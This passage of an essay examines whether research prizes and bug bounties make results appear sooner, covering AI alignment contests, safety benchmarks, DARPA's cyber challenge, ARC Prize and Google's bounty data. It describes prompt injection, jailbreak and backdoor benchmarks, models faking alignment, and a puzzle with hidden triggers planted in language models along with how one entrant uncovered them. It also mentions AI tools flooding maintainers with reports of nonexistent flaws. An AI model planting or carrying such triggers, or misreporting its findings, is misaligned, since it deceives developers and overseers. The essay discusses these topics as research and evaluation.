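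Another winning entry came from established researchers. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models' behaviour. Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three. The entry has the same abstract as a paper that Perez and a large group, mostly at Anthropic, posted in December 2022, the month after the contest was announced. The paper describes 154 sets of test questions, which the group can't have produced in that time. The judges may have been right that the entry was among the best, but the prize cannot have made the work appear any sooner.

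The entries on goal misgeneralisation led to less. The judge John Wentworth praised Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000, for an unusually good understanding of why systems learn the wrong goals, but said the proposal wasn't particularly promising. He found a new idea in Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry about the structure of human values, but little technical development of it. These comments are more consistent with a contest meant to spot talent than with one meant to produce techniques.

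One of the honourable mentions went to Jan Betley, who less than two years later led the discovery of emergent misalignment, the unexpected bad behaviour of models trained to write insecure code. The $1,000 award might have encouraged Betley to continue, but the later discovery doesn't show that it made a difference. People who enter alignment contests are already interested in alignment, and some of the hundreds who entered this one or the ELK prize would have become well known in the field anyway.

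### Paying for a study that was already finished

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a contest in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries on when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Six won prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, for a total of $225,000. These prizes were much larger than those the other contests had typically paid, and they went to arguments about risk rather than methods for reducing it.

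At least one of the six was public before the contest opened in March. In January, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow posted their essay, which argues from interest rates that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon. The prize may still have influenced them, because Open Philanthropy had announced the previous November that a contest was coming. One winner, Michael Cohen, argued in his entry that training AI systems to imitate people is probably safe. He later wrote an updated version with Marcus Hutter, who had shared a first prize in the AI Alignment Prize five years earlier.

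Schukraft writes that a different panel could easily have chosen different winners. That unpredictability weakens the incentive, because an author who can't tell what the judges will like has less reason to spend months on an entry. The judges also rewarded some clear arguments for conclusions they disagreed with, which makes sense for a funder looking for challenges to its own views but makes the outcome even harder to guess.

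At the same time, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In the tournament, forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022 and ended five months before the contest opened. The institute hadn't entered the contest, and Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, so the $75,000 was purely a recognition prize.

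The prize probably didn't change much of what the institute did next. In December 2022, nine months before the award, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, 84 times the value of the prize.

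## Do contests with a measurable target work better?

Entrants in the alignment contests had to guess what a panel of experts would like. A target that anyone can check removes most of that guesswork. If the goal is a score of 85 percent on a hidden test, a program can mark thousands of entries, and an unknown student competes on the same terms as a professor. OscarD argues that prizes suit problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and warns that entrants facing a panel may learn to impress the judges instead of doing good work.

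Entrants can also game the score, which is a proxy for what the funder cares about. The easiest way to raise it may do nothing for the real goal. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with the help of hand-built control software, and zero on an unfamiliar one. AI systems may also improve so fast that the target stops being difficult, or stops mattering, before anyone wins the prize.

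### Comparing the dates

Three dates help show whether a contest produced a result sooner: when the organisers announced it, when the winners began or posted their work, and when people outside the contest did something comparable. If the winners began before the announcement, the prize can at most have sped up their work. The third date roughly indicates when the field would have reached the result without the contest, though it has the same weaknesses as a runner-up's date in a race.

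Five recent contests have enough dates to compare. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and SafeBench paid for new tests of AI safety. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded systems that find and patch software flaws. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, rewards high scores on reasoning puzzles. It is an AI capabilities contest, but it has the clearest target of the five. Jane Street, working with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, offered $50,000 in a puzzle contest about triggers hidden in language models.

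| Contest | Announced | Winning work | Comparable work outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | June 2022 | Entries closed October 2022 | Similar failures reported from 2021 |
| SafeBench | March 2024 | Posted April 2024 to March 2025 | March and June 2024, for two of the top three winners |
| AI Cyber Challenge | August 2023 | Prototypes August 2024, final systems August 2025 | Finding flaws: November 2024. Patching them: October 2025 |
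| ARC Prize, first test | June 2024 | Nobody reached the target | December 2024 |
| ARC Prize, second test | March 2025 | Results December 2026 | By July 2026 |
| Jane Street puzzle | February 2026 | Spring 2026, one of three models solved | February 2026 |

None of these dates suggests a large speed-up. The case that a contest produced something useful sooner is strongest for the AI Cyber Challenge and probably weakest for SafeBench.

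### Failures that larger models outgrew

Language models usually get better at a task as developers train them with more computing power. In *inverse scaling*, they get worse. This worried safety researchers because it suggested that some failures would grow as AI systems advanced. One winning task asked a model to end a quote with the word "heavy" and gave it the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer "fonder".

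McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the contest described in *Inverse Scaling*. Each entrant had to submit at least 300 examples, plots showing that OpenAI's larger GPT-3 models did worse on them, and an argument for why the failure mattered. Anyone can produce this trend by swapping the right and wrong answers, because better models will then disagree with the answer key more often. To guard against this, the organisers had crowd workers check samples from each winning task, and the workers agreed with at least 98 percent of the answers. The organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have tailored their examples to.

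These checks still missed a problem with one winning entry, which tested a simple form of logical deduction. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would score either 100 percent or zero. Most models scored close to one or the other.

The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won the grand prize of $100,000 or any of the five second prizes of $20,000, so the organisers paid out about $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Many entries showed the trend clearly, but none made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. The higher prizes therefore depended on a judgement of importance, which a score could not measure.

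Many of the trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the tasks on Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters, and found that performance recovered at the largest sizes on six of the 11. McKenzie and colleagues count seven, but note that on three of those the largest PaLM model still did worse than the small ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt flattened or reversed the trend on all 11 tasks. GPT-4 later got almost everything right on the deduction task but still did worse than chance on the altered quotations.

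One finding has held up better. Larger models were more likely to follow instructions hidden in text they had only been asked to copy. This weakness, called *prompt injection*, is now a serious problem for AI agents that read web pages and email. The organisers expected the trend to continue. But people outside the contest were already publicising such attacks in September 2022, a month before the final deadline, so the entry's main contribution was evidence that the weakness could grow with model size.

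Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared entirely. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models did worse, or 3.9 to 11.3 percent of each benchmark. Some of these results may be due to chance, since any large set of problems will contain a few on which weaker models happen to do better.

The contest probably did collect examples faster than researchers would have published them one at a time. But researchers had already seen the phenomenon in 2021, when they found that larger models were less truthful on questions about common misconceptions. The contest produced a catalogue of failures sooner, many of which disappeared in the next generation of models without anyone working on them specifically. The prize's most lasting result may be the warning that trends in small models can reverse in large ones. Researchers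 might soon have discovered that anyway, because some tasks in BIG-Bench, an existing collection, showed the same pattern.

### Benchmarks already under way

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench contest offered $250,000 for new *benchmarks*, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. It ran from 25 March 2024 to 25 February 2025. A benchmark gives later researchers a measurable target, but the contest had no score for the benchmarks themselves, so a panel chose the winners. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the panel judged how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

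The rules in *$250K in Prizes* excluded benchmarks released before the launch. This kept the organisers from paying for work that was already public, but they could still pay for work that was nearly finished. They invited anyone who had already written a paper to submit it, as long as it was published after the launch date.

Eight of the nearly one hundred entries won. One winner, JailBreakV, is a collection of 28,000 attacks on models that can read images. It appeared in early April 2024, within two weeks of the launch, so its developers must have done nearly all the work before they could have heard of the prize. Poser, a test of methods for catching models that only pretend to be aligned, followed in May. AgentDojo appeared in June and a test of models' knowledge about themselves in July. Cybench, BackdoorLLM and a test of biology lab skills came out in August. Only CVE-Bench, which tests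 whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws, appeared after the deadline, in March 2025.

Seven of the eight winners were therefore public about six months or more before entries closed, so the deadline probably didn't hurry them. The May and June benchmarks were probably also under way at the launch. The August ones could have been built from scratch in the five months after the launch, so the dates alone don't rule out that the prize prompted them. CVE-Bench is the winner most likely to have been made with the contest in mind.

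The origins of the top winners also suggest that the prize made little difference, since AgentDojo and Cybench both came from teams with good academic reasons to finish them. AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents resist prompt injection, came out of joint research by the company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich. Its developers had already presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition*. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI agents, was a collaboration between two established research centres at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

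Other groups were building similar tests at the same time. Researchers at the University of Illinois posted InjecAgent, another test of prompt injection in agents, weeks before SafeBench opened, and a group at New York University posted a set of hacking challenges two months before Cybench. The field would not have gone long without either kind of test, though these benchmarks aren't interchangeable and the winners may well have been better.

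Most of SafeBench's $250,000 went to work that would have appeared at about the same time without the contest, so that money did little to get safety benchmarks built sooner. The contest could still have helped in ways that posting dates don't reflect. It required winners to make their code and data public by default, and its publicity may have led more researchers to use the benchmarks.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

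DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge spent far more. DARPA awarded $2 million to each of seven teams after a semifinal in August 2024 (DARPA, 2024), and a year later it paid the top three teams in the final $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Those prizes total $22.5 million, not counting another $1.4 million for getting the technology into critical software. The semifinal awards also supported the finalists while they built their final systems, so they worked partly like grants.

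The target was easy to check because the organisers had planted flaws in real open-source software. Each team's system ran without human help and earned points for proving that a flaw existed, patching it, and working quickly. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, after an average of 45 minutes. Between the semifinal and the final, the share of flaws found rose from 37 to 86 percent and the share patched rose from 25 to 68 percent.

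The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. These flaws are better evidence than the planted ones, because a system that had only learned to spot artificial flaws would have missed them. The software's maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time. The other 17 might have stayed undiscovered for some time, but the contest was too short to show how long.

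DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties that run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison is too generous to the contest because a "task" could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed at the same one, as DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. Neither the $152 nor the $6,600 includes the prize money or two years of engineers' salaries.

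AI companies were building similar systems without the prize. Google described a forerunner of its agent Big Sleep in June 2024, before the semifinal, and announced that November that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. In October 2025 Google presented CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. It said CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months, so the agent was fixing real software before the challenge's final. OpenAI announced a flaw-finding agent, Aardvark, the same month, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code.

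The two efforts were connected. Google's researchers said they chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, had found a less serious flaw in it during the semifinal. All the finalists relied on commercial language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. Those models improved a great deal between August 2024 and August 2025, which must explain some of the teams' progress. Trail of Bits says the top two teams spent the most on language models, while the third-placed team spent about half as much.

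AI systems that find and patch flaws would therefore have existed by about the end of 2025 without the challenge. The challenge probably helped most by making such systems free. All seven finalists agreed to release theirs as open source, and four did so on the day of the results, whereas the companies kept control of who could use their agents. A volunteer who maintains a small project may have gained a usable tool a year or more sooner, if the tool works well outside the contest. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes the further work this took, with Team Atlanta and the Linux Foundation working the following year on a common framework for using the systems on real projects.

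### A target that company models reached first

The researcher François Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People usually find this easy. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a 2020 contest using the test offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, and the best team solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles.

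Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million, including a $600,000 grand prize for the first team to score 85 percent. The contest offered about fifty times as much money as the 2020 one and drew 1,430 teams, 57 percent more. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the contest, but no team won the grand prize.

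Prize money and publicity did draw effort to the test. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded startups shifted their priorities to work on it, and that several large company labs started internal projects. Some of this work presumably displaced other projects.

Two weeks after the organisers announced the 2024 winners, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on a similar set of hidden puzzles, using a very large computing budget. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize promised to keep the grand prize going until someone produced an efficient open-source system that scored 85 percent. o3 was neither efficient nor open, but if the aim was to find out whether AI could solve these puzzles at all, OpenAI had answered that question without needing the $600,000 prize as an incentive.

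The organisers then moved the contest to a harder test. They offered $700,000 for a score of 85 percent and required each entry to run on four modest graphics processors with no internet access, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent and used 20 cents of computing per puzzle.

Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, won the ARC Prize's first grand prize in December 2026, scoring 91.25 percent and beating 3,542 other teams, according to the initiative's press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already scoring over 90 percent on the same test by July, at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

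Progress outside the contest probably helped the contestants too. In an early round of the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, the newest test, ARC Prize (2026) gave awards to entries that ran on Qwen and Gemma, language models that Alibaba and Google had released for anyone to use. Entrants in 2026 had much better models to build on than those in 2024, so the jump from 24 to 91 percent in one year doesn't show how much the prize money achieved.

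ARC-AGI-3 went out of date even faster. When it came out in March 2026, every leading company model scored below 1 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for that model. According to Faisal, by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent under the standard conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent without software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next and 100 percent with it. The best contest entry scored 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize for this test remains unclaimed. The organisers plan a fourth test for early 2027.

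ARC Prize most plausibly sped up work on methods that are cheap to run and open to the public. Companies had little reason to publish a system that runs offline on four small processors, and the contest paid only for solutions that other people could inspect and reuse. Its entrants reached 85 percent on the second test at least five months after a company did, but anyone can now download their solutions.

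### A hidden trigger that only the organisers could confirm

The Jane Street puzzle is much closer to safety research. A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and a developer would want to find any before releasing the model. Jane Street put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and into a much smaller warm-up model, then challenged the public to find them.

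tushard relays the official result. About 15 people solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model recite the golden ratio. Three people fully solved the first large model, whose trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. Nobody fully solved the other two.

The puzzle doesn't seem to have produced a new technique. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant spent about a month trying to find the triggers by prompting the models and studying their internal activity. On the last day, the entrant compared the altered weights with the original DeepSeek-V3 and looked for the words that the changes were most sensitive to. The letter "O" and the full stop stood out in the first model, and the entrant used Google's Gemini to help work out that they formed a Game of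 Life board. The entrant concluded, "I did not find new ways, and just tried to stick to the basics". Comparing weights also requires a clean copy of the model, which investigators may not have.

Comparable research appeared outside the contest in the month it opened. Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) introduces a scanner, built by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and coauthors, that detects backdoors in language models and reconstructs their triggers. At least one team of contestants borrowed from it. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* credits the paper with the idea of giving the models nearly empty prompts to see what they would produce, although the paper's method of generating candidate triggers didn't work for the team.

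Jane Street could check an answer instantly, but the entrants couldn't. Kruger (2026) claimed on 23 March, in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, to have solved all three large models, but the official result contradicts this. zxsimon used three separate methods that pointed to the same trigger theme in the third model, and ran control experiments that seemed to support it. tushard found that opening the prompt with "Current year: 2025." made the first model write less secure password code, but that wasn't the planted backdoor either. Someone inspecting a real model for sabotage would face similar false leads with no organiser to rule them out, so even a good prize entry could fall well short of a method that developers can trust.

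## Do software bug bounties find flaws that others would miss?

Jane Street and DARPA planted flaws and paid people to find them. A software bug bounty pays for flaws that the company doesn't know about, which is closer to what a safety team needs. Netscape started an early one in 1995, and the largest programmes have since collected thousands of reports. Their records include duplicates, where two people found the same flaw independently, so they are better evidence than most prize records of how soon somebody else would have made a discovery.

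### From report to payment

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's programmes, which are typical. A bug hunter sends in a report with steps to reproduce the flaw. A security engineer then checks whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do, a step known as *triage*. If the report passes, the engineer files a bug with the team that owns the product, and a panel sets the reward, usually within two or three weeks. A published table gives the maximum reward for each kind of flaw. Most reports never lead to a filed bug, and a hunter normally earns nothing for a flaw that Google's staff or another outsider found first.

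Suppose a hunter reports a browser flaw in March that the company's staff would have found in April. The bounty revealed the flaw a month earlier, which matters only if an attacker already knew about it or would have found it during that month. The payment achieved nothing if nobody else would have found the flaw before the company rewrote that part of the browser.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that a report's value depends on the chance that an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw before a well-meaning person reported it. In a simple race model, this chance is the rate at which attackers find the flaw divided by the combined rate for attackers and everyone else. If staff find flaws ten times as fast as attackers do, then for one in eleven outside reports, an attacker would otherwise have found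 the flaw first.

Reporting a flaw can do harm, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and many users install patches late. Atefi and colleagues cite Eric Rescorla, who questioned in 2005 whether finding security holes was a good idea. His argument works only if hidden flaws tend to stay hidden. Bruce Schneier took the opposite view, that when one person finds a flaw, someone else probably has recently found it or soon will.

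### How often do two people report the same flaw?

Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 from 2012 to 2022 on Firefox. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second person later reported it. They also separated stable releases, which ordinary people use, from development releases, which mostly testers use. Between 4 and 12 percent of flaws were rediscovered.

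Patching lowers these rates, so they don't mean that around 90 percent of the flaws would have stayed hidden. Once the company fixes a flaw, nobody can find it in the current version. A company that fixed every flaw within an hour would see almost no duplicates, however easy its flaws were to find.

Assuming a constant hazard rate gives a rough correction. In Chromium's stable releases, hunters rediscovered 8.63 percent of flaws, and a fix took 81 days on average. Setting exp(−81h) equal to 1 − 0.0863 gives a hazard rate, h, of about 0.0011 a day, or 0.41 a year. If nobody fixed a flaw, the chance of rediscovery within a year would then be 1 − exp(−0.41), or about a third. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other releases.

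| Release | Flaws rediscovered | Mean time to fix | Implied rediscovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 81 days | 34% |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 12 days | 72% |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 74 days | 38% |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 103 days | 37% |

Chromium's development releases have the lowest raw rate but the highest implied rate, even though only 198 outsiders reported flaws in them, compared with 1,297 for the stable releases. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find during development, and that people catch many of the easy ones before a stable release. The Firefox figures support this less clearly.

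The one-third figure is rough, mainly because the rate of rediscovery isn't constant. Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries cluster in the first few days after the first report, then continue at a low rate for a long time. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for years. If half of Chromium's rediscoveries came in the first week, for example, the chance of rediscovery within a year would be about 24 percent instead of a third. They also considered whether hunters cause the clusters by saving up flaws until a stable release, but found no sign that either company pays more for flaws in stable releases.

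The time to fix also varies widely around the average. Staff fixed a fifth of the flaws within five days, while low-severity flaws in Chromium took 114 days on average. This variation makes the result of the calculation slightly too low, but the clustering probably matters more.

A bigger problem for estimating what bounties add is that many of the second finders were bounty hunters too. Some of them would not have been looking without the bounty, so duplicate reports overstate how soon anyone else would have found the flaw. But duplicate reports also miss some rediscoveries, because attackers don't report the flaws they find and employees have no reason to report a flaw they can see is already on file. The data aren't enough to tell which error is larger.

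Earlier studies found similar raw rediscovery rates. Atefi and colleagues cite 4.6 percent for Chromium in a 2013 study, and 7.69 percent for flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, although the second figure is based on only 14 rediscoveries. Both rates depend on how quickly the companies fixed the flaws, so neither is an annual rate.

*SoK*, a review of AI and software vulnerabilities (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a much lower annual estimate, that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held *zero-days* (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) each year. At a constant rate, it would take an average of 17 years for someone else to find such a flaw. The two estimates could both be right, because people who keep a flaw to use or sell have good reason to choose one that others are unlikely to find. A bounty could save years if it brings in flaws like these,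 but may save only days or weeks if it pays for easy ones.

### Outsiders, staff and attackers

Outsiders sent in 48 percent of the Chromium bug reports and 30 percent of the Firefox ones. If outsiders found the same flaws as staff, a company might do better to hire more staff.

Atefi and colleagues found that the flaws staff and outsiders reported differed significantly in severity, type, affected component and programming language. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already freed. In Firefox, staff most often reported flaws in the JavaScript compiler, and outsiders in the part that handles the structure of web pages. Outsiders also concentrated on stable releases. In Chromium, 79 percent of their reports affected stable releases, compared with 50 percent of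 staff reports.

Atefi and colleagues take these differences as evidence that bounties complement internal teams. They are some evidence, but with thousands of reports, a statistical test will detect even small differences. Different averages also don't show that staff would have missed any particular flaw. Staff may have left some areas alone because they knew outsiders were covering them.

For the comparison with attackers, Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 flaws that attackers had used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, out of more than 31,000 reports. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, and 71 percent were high-severity, compared with 45 percent of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often used flaws in a component that outsiders rarely reported on. Bounty hunters could probably do more good by spending more time on the kinds of flaw that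 attackers use.

The reports outside the 55 cases may still have been useful, because a flaw that a company fixes before any attacker finds it never appears on a list of exploited ones. Attackers who find a flaw can use it for a long time. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

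Google's main bug bounty programme offers a test of whether hunters find more when a company pays more. In July 2024, Google raised the programme's top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards there had barely changed since 2013, and Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, knew of no major competitor that changed its rewards in the following months.

Wang and colleagues counted the distinct vulnerabilities that outsiders reported between January 2023 and December 2024, leaving out flaws from special grants and live events. The main programme, including a cloud programme that split off from it in October 2024, received 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. These received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers.

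They compared monthly averages before and after the change. They also fitted a trend line to the months on each side of July 2024 and measured the jump between the two lines, which helps separate the effect of the reward from growth already under way. The table also gives the *elasticity*, the percentage change in flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid.

| Type of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Estimated jump in July 2024 | Elasticity (95% interval) |
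|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | 10.1 (p = 0.27) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | 6.3 (p = 0.42) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5, 4.7 | 4.0 (p = 0.07) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier of targets | about 0.3, 3.3 | 2.3 (p = 0.03) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The evidence that higher rewards increased the total number of flaws found is weak. The monthly average rose 37 percent, compared with 11 percent in the other two programmes, but the estimated jump could easily be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud products, which had their own launch publicity that autumn, the total no longer rose.

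The evidence is stronger for top-tier flaws, which affect Google's most sensitive services. They rose from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, with no similar rise in the comparison programmes. The rise remained when cloud products were excluded. However, Google's published reward table did not call these targets "Tier 0" until the July change, so some of the increase could reflect how reviewers classified the flaws.

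The elasticity of 7.24 is much less precise than it looks. Taken literally, it means a 10 percent higher reward brings in 72 percent more top-tier flaws, but the interval runs from 22 to 324 percent. Very few such flaws came in before the change, so a handful more or fewer would shift the estimate a lot. Average payments are also noisy. They rose 76 percent in the comparison programmes even though the posted rewards stayed the same.

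For flaws in general, an elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the reward brings in about a fifth more flaws. Google's average payment per flaw rose from $1,507 to $4,175, and its monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The increase in spending works out to roughly $11,500 for each extra flaw, though the flaws were also more serious on average. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that an earlier study, covering more than 3,800 months of bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne, also found a low elasticity. The earlier study's explanation was that hunters mostly work for reasons other than money.

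The number of top-tier flaws seemed to taper off later in 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these flaws became harder to find after hunters had found many of them in late 2024. If so, the higher reward led hunters to find some flaws sooner. But AI tools and competitors' higher rewards had changed the market by then, so the later figures are hard to interpret.

### Where the extra flaws came from

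After Google raised its rewards, the number of people sending in their first report each month stayed about the same, but a small group of those who joined after July 2024 were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Veterans also found more top-tier flaws than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across a flaw while using Google's products and don't care much about the exact reward, while a few professionals go where the pay is best.

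The veterans must have taken some of this time from other work. The share of flaws in the middle tier fell by about half, which works out to a drop from about ten a month to about seven. Google was probably happy with the exchange, but someone else now had to find those middle-tier flaws, or they went undiscovered for longer.

The productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. None of the most productive had moved from another Google programme, and only Google had raised its rewards, which gave professionals studying Microsoft's or Apple's software a new reason to switch. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, along with the possibilities that the higher rewards attracted a different kind of newcomer or that the same kind worked harder. They have no data on what anyone did outside Google.

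If the newcomers did switch from another company's program, Google's flaws came to light sooner at the expense of delays in finding that company's flaws. The elasticity for Google would then overstate the effect of every company raising its rewards at once. Wang and colleagues also don't settle whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws, and they call this a major question for future work.

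### The flood of AI-written reports

Many people used language models to write bug reports in 2025, and many of these reports described flaws that didn't exist. The makers of Turso, a database, complained that such a report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer. The platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues.

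Many programmes changed their rules or closed. The table draws on SecurityWeek, IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* and TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

| Programme | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| curl | January 2026 | Ended its bounty |
| HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Paused new submissions |
| Google Chrome | April 2026 | Cut rewards, some of them tenfold |
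| Turso | May 2026 | Ended its bounty |
| GitHub | May 2026 | Tightened its standards and replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk flaws |
| Google open-source software | October 2026 | Stopped taking reports of product flaws, with an update due in early 2027 |

Wang and colleagues used the last of these as one of their two comparison programmes. Google said the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. It had already warned in March about reports of imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000, but it has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason (Tom's Hardware, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*).

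Curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, stopped paying for reports of flaws but still accepts them. Its bounty began in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025. He hoped ending the rewards would remove the incentive to send in junk.

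The junk reports stopped, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent described real flaws. Nearly all the bug hunters now used AI. A month later, in *The pressure* (2026), he expected curl to publish at least 60 flaws in 2026, compared with the roughly 13 a year it had confirmed under the bounty.

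Stenberg heard the same from people on more than two dozen other projects, so the better reports probably had more to do with better AI tools than with the end of curl's bounty. Rewards might have brought in even more reports, but curl received far more valid ones without a bounty than it ever had with one, so it is hard to argue that hunters needed the money. Most of the flaws were minor, although the 22 awaiting release in October included one that Stenberg rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*).

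### When many people run the same search

AI tools have also made duplicates much more common. According to wtarreau's *Significant raise of reports* (2026), reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and most are now correct. Duplicates also began arriving every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (quoted in Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

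Bagnall (2026), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, estimates that "maybe a third" of valid flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Finders commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If Samba's duplicates all arrived within 90 days, a constant hazard rate would imply about an 80 percent chance of rediscovery within a year, compared with a third for Chromium's stable releases before 2023. The Samba figure is one developer's impression, and clustering probably inflates the 80 percent estimate too. But if the true rate is anywhere near that high, a typical bounty now saves much less time.

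Some flaws are still hard to find a second time. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether other AI models could find real flaws that AI systems had already discovered, given the files that contained them. Most could be found again, but no single run found them all. Every model found 21 of the flaws, and 11 were found by none. Repeated runs found more, and spreading the same number of runs across different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws. A second hunter using the same model can therefore find flaws the first one missed, but a hunter using a different model will probably find more.

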